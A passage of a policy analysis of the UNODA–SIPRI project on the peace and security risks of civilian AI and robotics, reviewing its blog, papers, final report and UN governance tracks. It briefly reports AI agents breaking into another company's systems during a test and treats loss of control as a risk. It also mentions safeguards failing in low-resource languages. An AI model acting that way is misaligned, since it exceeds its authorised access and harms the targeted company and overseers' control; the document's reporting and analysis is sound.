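A pledge by manufacturers does not bind their customers, so the company has looked for technical ways to detect misuse. Boulanin and colleagues cite the episode for its methods of detecting when someone has weaponised a robot, is using it to fire a weapon, or has taken it somewhere with gunfire. Nearby gunfire is an ambiguous sign because police might send a robot into a shooting to look for wounded people. The company would therefore need more information before disabling the robot.

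The blog also published posts by people outside the project. In a February 2025 post, Samuel Segun of the Global Centre on AI Governance discusses open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These models are inexpensive and open to inspection, but Segun warns that criminals and extremists can use them for propaganda, phishing and malware. He reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorists and violent extremists.

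Segun acknowledges that the extremists did not necessarily use open-source models, so the figure cannot show how much openness adds to the danger. He also lists GPT-3 and GPT-4 as open-source models, although OpenAI never released either for download. His remedies include built-in safeguards, security certification and keeping the riskiest models closed. But as with drone software, a capable attacker could remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

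Leonard Günzel, an engineer who works on underwater robots, wrote a more personal post. Research robots are yellow and military ones are grey, and he once heard a colleague say that a project partner could simply repaint its robots and sell them to the military. Günzel was never required to take an ethics course, even during his master's degree. He recalls fellow students saying that if they did not build something, someone else would. He proposes compulsory ethics seminars, taught by engineering staff partly because engineering students tend to dislike humanities courses.

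UNODA and SIPRI published no audience figures for the podcast or the blog. The ten podcast episodes featured well-known guests, but it is unknown how many developers they reached.

### Articles for engineers and the open robotics paper

*IEEE Spectrum*, the IEEE's magazine, gave the project a way to reach readers who might not visit a UN website. In July 2024 it published an article by Boulanin and others on the need to teach AI developers about the risks to peace and security. In June 2025 it published an article by Righetti and Boulanin on open-source robotics, and UNODA reprinted it as one of the ten blog posts. There are no published readership figures for either article.

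In their June 2025 article, Righetti and Boulanin think that misuse of open robotics research is more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, because misusing robotics research takes far fewer resources. They are probably right about likelihood, but this does not show that robotics is the greater risk overall, since an engineered pathogen could kill millions of people while a home-made drone might kill a few.

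Righetti and Boulanin developed the article into their January 2026 paper on open robotics. The paper is linked to the project through its EU funding, its authors' roles in the project, and Ovink's comments on a draft. They propose teaching responsible robotics, rewarding risk assessment, moderating the spread of high-risk material, and setting red lines.

Moderation would include screening papers before they appear online and controlling access to certain code. Righetti and Boulanin want the robotics community to run these checks itself, partly to avoid state regulation that could harm open science. They present their plan as a change in research culture and do not call for more regulation, though they leave open the possibility of rules specific to robotics.

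Red lines would mark uses of robots that the community refuses to support. Righetti and Boulanin consider the existing pledge against weaponised robots very narrow, but they expect agreement on anything broader to be difficult. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and are still widely divided, although they agreed on some general principles in 2019. Righetti and Boulanin therefore suggest that individuals and companies begin with their own lists of unacceptable uses and write them into licences. They concede that such licences may be too weak a legal basis for holding violators to account, but they like that the terms could apply in every country.

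The war in Ukraine shows how hard it would be to agree on licence terms. A ban on all military use would have forbidden Ukrainian soldiers from adapting open-source drone software to defend their country, and many roboticists would think that prohibition wrong. A licence that made an exception for self-defence would leave the developer to decide which side in a war was defending itself.

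## The final report's argument and the project's place in UN work on AI

The handbook was for people who build AI, but Boulanin and colleagues wrote the project's final report mainly for people who govern it, including diplomats in the First Committee and members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. They argue that developers could prevent or reduce most of the risks that civilian AI poses to peace, but that competition will discourage many developers from doing so unless governments step in.

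### Misuse, accidents and structural change

Boulanin and colleagues sort the risks mainly by how the harm comes about. One of their examples of misuse is a fake audio recording that appeared online in the last days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when parties were not supposed to discuss the election in the media. In it, the pro-European candidate seemed to talk about how to rig the result. He denied it was genuine and lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Researchers still disagree about whether the recording changed the outcome, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped make it.

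Chatbots can cause harm without anyone meaning to deceive. Their false statements accumulate online, and people find it harder to know what to believe. Boulanin and colleagues connect this to security with a hypothetical cyberattack that paralyses part of a country's economy. If citizens no longer trusted official information, their government would have more trouble calming demands for retaliation against a suspected attacker. This is plausible, but it depends on a long chain of causes, and Boulanin and colleagues give no case in which it has happened.

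Structural risks arise from the spread of AI through whole economies and political systems. If AI quickly replaced many workers, unemployment could cause unrest and strengthen more antagonistic political movements. AI can also increase rivalry between states. The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, and China's responses included a UN General Assembly resolution criticising multilateral export controls.

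The experts consulted by the project agreed that people misuse AI and disagreed only about how much damage this does. They disagreed about both the likelihood of accidental and structural risks and the damage these could do. Experts from the Global North were the most likely to raise loss of control and the mass replacement of workers. Experts who come from or study the Global South more often raised the inequality and ecological damage that AI already causes.

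Boulanin and colleagues class AI escaping human control as a speculative risk, and stress that many people in the field find it highly implausible. Incidents in 2026 have weakened that view. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in breaking into another company's systems during a test.

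### One remedy for many risks

Boulanin and colleagues think policymakers can act without first settling these disagreements. Responsible innovation is a method, so a team can apply it to a chatbot as well as to a drone. They therefore conclude that wider use of it could prevent or reduce "most, if not all" of the risks.

Boulanin and colleagues also argue that work on one risk need not take away from work on another, and cite a talk by Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. That may be true of Google, but in a firm of ten people, time spent on one risk leaves less for the others. They themselves report the complaint that philanthropic funders have drawn researchers away from present harms and towards existential risk.

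Job loss is a hard case for their conclusion. Suppose a company sells a program that does the work of a junior bookkeeper. Its engineers can make the program accurate and difficult to use for fraud, but they cannot control how many bookkeepers their customers dismiss. If the company withdraws the program, a competitor will probably sell a similar one. Any unrest would result from thousands of such sales, none of which looked dangerous to the seller. Retraining and unemployment insurance, which are matters for governments, would do more to prevent it.

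Developers have more influence over some other structural problems. AI companies depend on large numbers of data labelers, many of them in the Global South, and can pay them better and protect them from graphic material. Companies can also make their safeguards work in more languages. Boulanin and colleagues cite research in which models gave harmful answers to requests in languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

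Developers can do much less about rivalry between states. If a company releases an advanced model openly, armies and armed groups everywhere can use it, but if the company keeps it closed, states that feel left behind may seek power in other ways, including through destabilising weapons. Boulanin and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible. A developer who followed their advice and assessed the release carefully would therefore find that either choice carries a risk and that no design change removes both risks.

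"Most, if not all" is therefore too strong. Responsible innovation is well suited to addressing misuse, technical failure and the structural harms that a company causes through its own operations, but it can do little about harms that result from the combined choices of many companies, customers and governments.

### The missing politics

The social scientist Michiel van Oudheusden made a broader objection in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (2014). Supporters of responsible innovation want scientists, companies and the public to deliberate together about the purposes of new technology, but he thinks they largely ignore the politics of these discussions, including who sets the terms and whose view prevails. In *Responsible innovation in business* (2019), Teunis Brand and Vincent Blok found a related tension between open deliberation and market competition. A company that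 discusses its plans with outsiders may lose its lead over competitors.

Boulanin and colleagues cite van Oudheusden's article only to support their description of how responsible innovation works. They come closest to answering it when they admit that responsible innovation is no "cure-all", meaning that a team looking for one set of risks may miss others. Outside advice can correct that, but it does not help an engineer who has seen the risk and whose manager wants to release the product anyway.

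Some of the evidence in the final report supports van Oudheusden. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several European governments became less worried about the weaponisation of civilian technology, because Ukraine's forces were defending the country with modified commercial products. Germany began to reconsider the rules that keep some of its universities out of military research. The European Commission proposed allowing dual-use projects in the EU research programme that starts in 2028. Governments had changed their minds about which uses they could accept, although the technology was no safer, and a developer's risk assessment could not have settled that question for them.

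### Competition and minimum standards

The final report gives a mixed picture of current practice. Twelve companies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and all gave priority to misuse. Small firms and universities lagged well behind. Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn as exceptions that have tried to make ethics and responsible innovation a normal part of teaching. Three of the four had been partners in the project's workshops, so there may be others that the organisers did not know about.

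Companies can also abandon good practice quickly. Google and Anthropic reportedly rushed their own products after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 (Boulanin and colleagues misdate the release to late 2023). Many safety staff left OpenAI because they thought it was taking too little care. In 2025 Meta and YouTube announced looser restrictions, around the time the new US administration was attacking some companies' safeguards as partisan.

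Boulanin and colleagues explain this as a collective action problem. For example, two companies with similar models might each consider spending another six months on testing. If both wait, neither loses ground and the public is safer, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers. Each company therefore has a reason to release early whatever its rival does, even if each would prefer that both waited. A rule that binds both companies removes the penalty for waiting, which is why Boulanin and colleagues want governments to ensure minimum standards and coordinate them internationally.

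This is a good argument for regulating companies that answer to the same government. But the same problem arises between governments, because a state that requires six months of testing may fear falling behind one that does not. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that talk of American dominance over China has made the US less willing to coordinate. They expect states to solve the problem for companies but do not explain how states would solve it among themselves.

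The project ended, oddly, with a call for minimum standards, which the Council had barred it from setting. The authors kept to the rule, since they only recommended that others act, and they present the report's views as their own, not those of SIPRI, UNODA or the EU. The project began from the idea that the civilian AI community could govern itself, but after three years of talking to that community, its organisers concluded that self-governance would not be enough.

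The EU already has something close to a minimum standard. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the code of practice for general-purpose AI models that the EU released in 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who follow it assess four risks by default:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
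- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

By January 2026 most major AI companies had signed. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had joined. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding obligations under the AI Act. The final report blurs this distinction by describing the Act's requirements for such models as voluntary. In late 2025 the Commission also moved to simplify the Act itself and slow its implementation.

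### What the authors recommend

| Addressed to | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Universities | Teach responsible innovation in technical classes; reward it through peer review, prizes and promotion; bring engineering students together with other disciplines |
| Companies | Disclose more about how they assess risks; let vetted outsiders test models without safety restrictions; support research on better tests |
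| Small firms | Use free online checklists or get outside help |
| States | Encourage universities to teach the subject; build independent testing capacity; give companies practical guidance |
| International organisations | Help states to understand the risks; coordinate with one another; pool resources for testing |

The most useful item for companies is probably the one on testing without safety restrictions. When a public chatbot refuses to answer an outside expert's question about pathogens, the expert learns that the filter worked that time but still doesn't know what the model could tell someone who got past the filter.

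The advice to states is surprisingly mild. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that governments must ensure minimum standards, and they mention a "standard-setting function" when they introduce their recommendations. Yet none of the three recommendations to states would require a company to do anything. A government could carry out all three without changing the pressure to release early. The authors may have thought modest proposals stood a better chance in 2025. They point out that states can start on this work without a new treaty or agency.

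### The gap between civilian and military talks

UN members have discussed AI along two separate tracks, and Boulanin and colleagues argue that both have largely neglected the weaponisation of civilian AI. States largely left it out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, because military AI was outside the scope of the negotiations. The second track, which includes talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), has concentrated on AI that armed forces develop for themselves.

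If an armed group adapts a commercial drone's tracking software for an attack, diplomats on the military track can discuss the weapon but have little to do with the company that made the software. How the company should develop its software is a subject for the civilian track, where diplomats can't discuss the attack. National governments often have the same problem, since an economy ministry may promote responsible AI while other ministries deal with cyberattacks, election interference and weapons.

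The gap is narrower for chemical and biological weapons. States that belong to the two conventions banning them have already begun discussing with experts and companies how AI could help someone make such weapons. Boulanin and colleagues propose a joint working group in which UNODA and other UN bodies would connect this work with the talks on conventional and nuclear weapons. They also suggest that the General Assembly ask UNODA to support states' discussions of AI within the UN's new permanent mechanism on cybersecurity.

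The General Assembly has since kept the two tracks apart. In August 2025 it agreed the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bruun and colleagues report that the mandates of both cover only non-military uses. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with Israel, Russia and the United States among those against. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Companies and researchers could take part, but the subject was military AI. The final report had come out only weeks before the vote, so it can hardly have influenced the text.

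The expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva had until the end of 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement, and a review conference in November was to decide what would follow. Civilian technology was a minor topic in the talks on these weapons. When 96 states met in New York in May 2025 for informal consultations, some welcomed the chance to discuss how the weapons might spread to non-state groups. The Security Council can also consider both civilian and military AI. At its open debate on AI in September 2025, states discussed misuse and loss of control, though South Korea had convened the meeting without seeking a decision.

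Boulanin and colleagues had asked the scientific panel to make international peace and security a standing item on its agenda. The panel has gone some way towards this. It released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026, and its page for the report lists security under one of seven domains. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI could let novices cause harm through cyberattacks, disinformation and biotechnology. The project taught students about these kinds of misuse, and the panel could cover them without discussing how armies use AI.

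The panel went further in September 2026 with a brief on the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a local failure could spread across borders, and AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel thus raised a question of international security while studying a civilian company's test. This fits the project's central claim but is weak evidence of the project's influence, because a panel on the risks of AI would very likely have covered such an incident anyway.

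The Global Dialogue's broad agenda includes open-source models and human oversight. The UN scheduled the Dialogue's first full meeting for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva and the second for May 2027 in New York. The United States, which has the largest AI companies, has rejected the initiative, arguing that global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. It is therefore outside the forum where states might have discussed minimum standards for those companies.

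Bruun and colleagues do not record any state or UN body taking up the proposals that concern UNODA by early 2026. Two of the three also wrote the final report, so they would probably have mentioned it if one had.

### Related work at SIPRI and UNIDIR

The project's focus on civilian AI was unusual even within SIPRI. SIPRI lists 13 publications on AI and related technology from January 2025 to February 2026, and the project's final report is the only one with civilian AI in its title. Eight have military AI, autonomous weapons or nuclear risk in their titles, and cover subjects such as bias in military AI and how armed forces should buy it. Most of this research is useful to governments and arms control specialists, but there is little in it to help a robotics student decide whether to publish her code.

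There was a similar division at the UN. While UNODA was running the project, *Governance of artificial intelligence in the military domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024) set out the opportunities and risks of military AI and the options for governing it multilaterally. The paper was for the international community and mainly concerned what states should agree among themselves.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has a roundtable that more closely resembles the project's dialogues, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which it set up with Microsoft and other partners in March 2024. UNIDIR is part of the UN but independent of the Secretariat, to which UNODA belongs. In a June 2025 session transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina said the roundtable brought together experts from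 countries including China, Russia, the United States, Kenya and Ecuador.

RAISE and the UNODA–SIPRI project both sought out companies and people from several regions, but they had different purposes. Afina described RAISE as a way to overcome distrust between countries, lay the foundation for global governance and strengthen responsible practice in security and defence. Its participants are established experts who may be able to influence policy. UNODA and SIPRI also held expert meetings, but they directed much of their effort at students who were training to build AI.

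Microsoft also took part in the project's discussions, but it has a larger role in RAISE, as a founding partner. That role gives UNIDIR access to technical knowledge that diplomats often lack, but it also lets a company with a commercial interest in the rules help shape the discussion about them. Van Oudheusden's criticism concerns this kind of influence.
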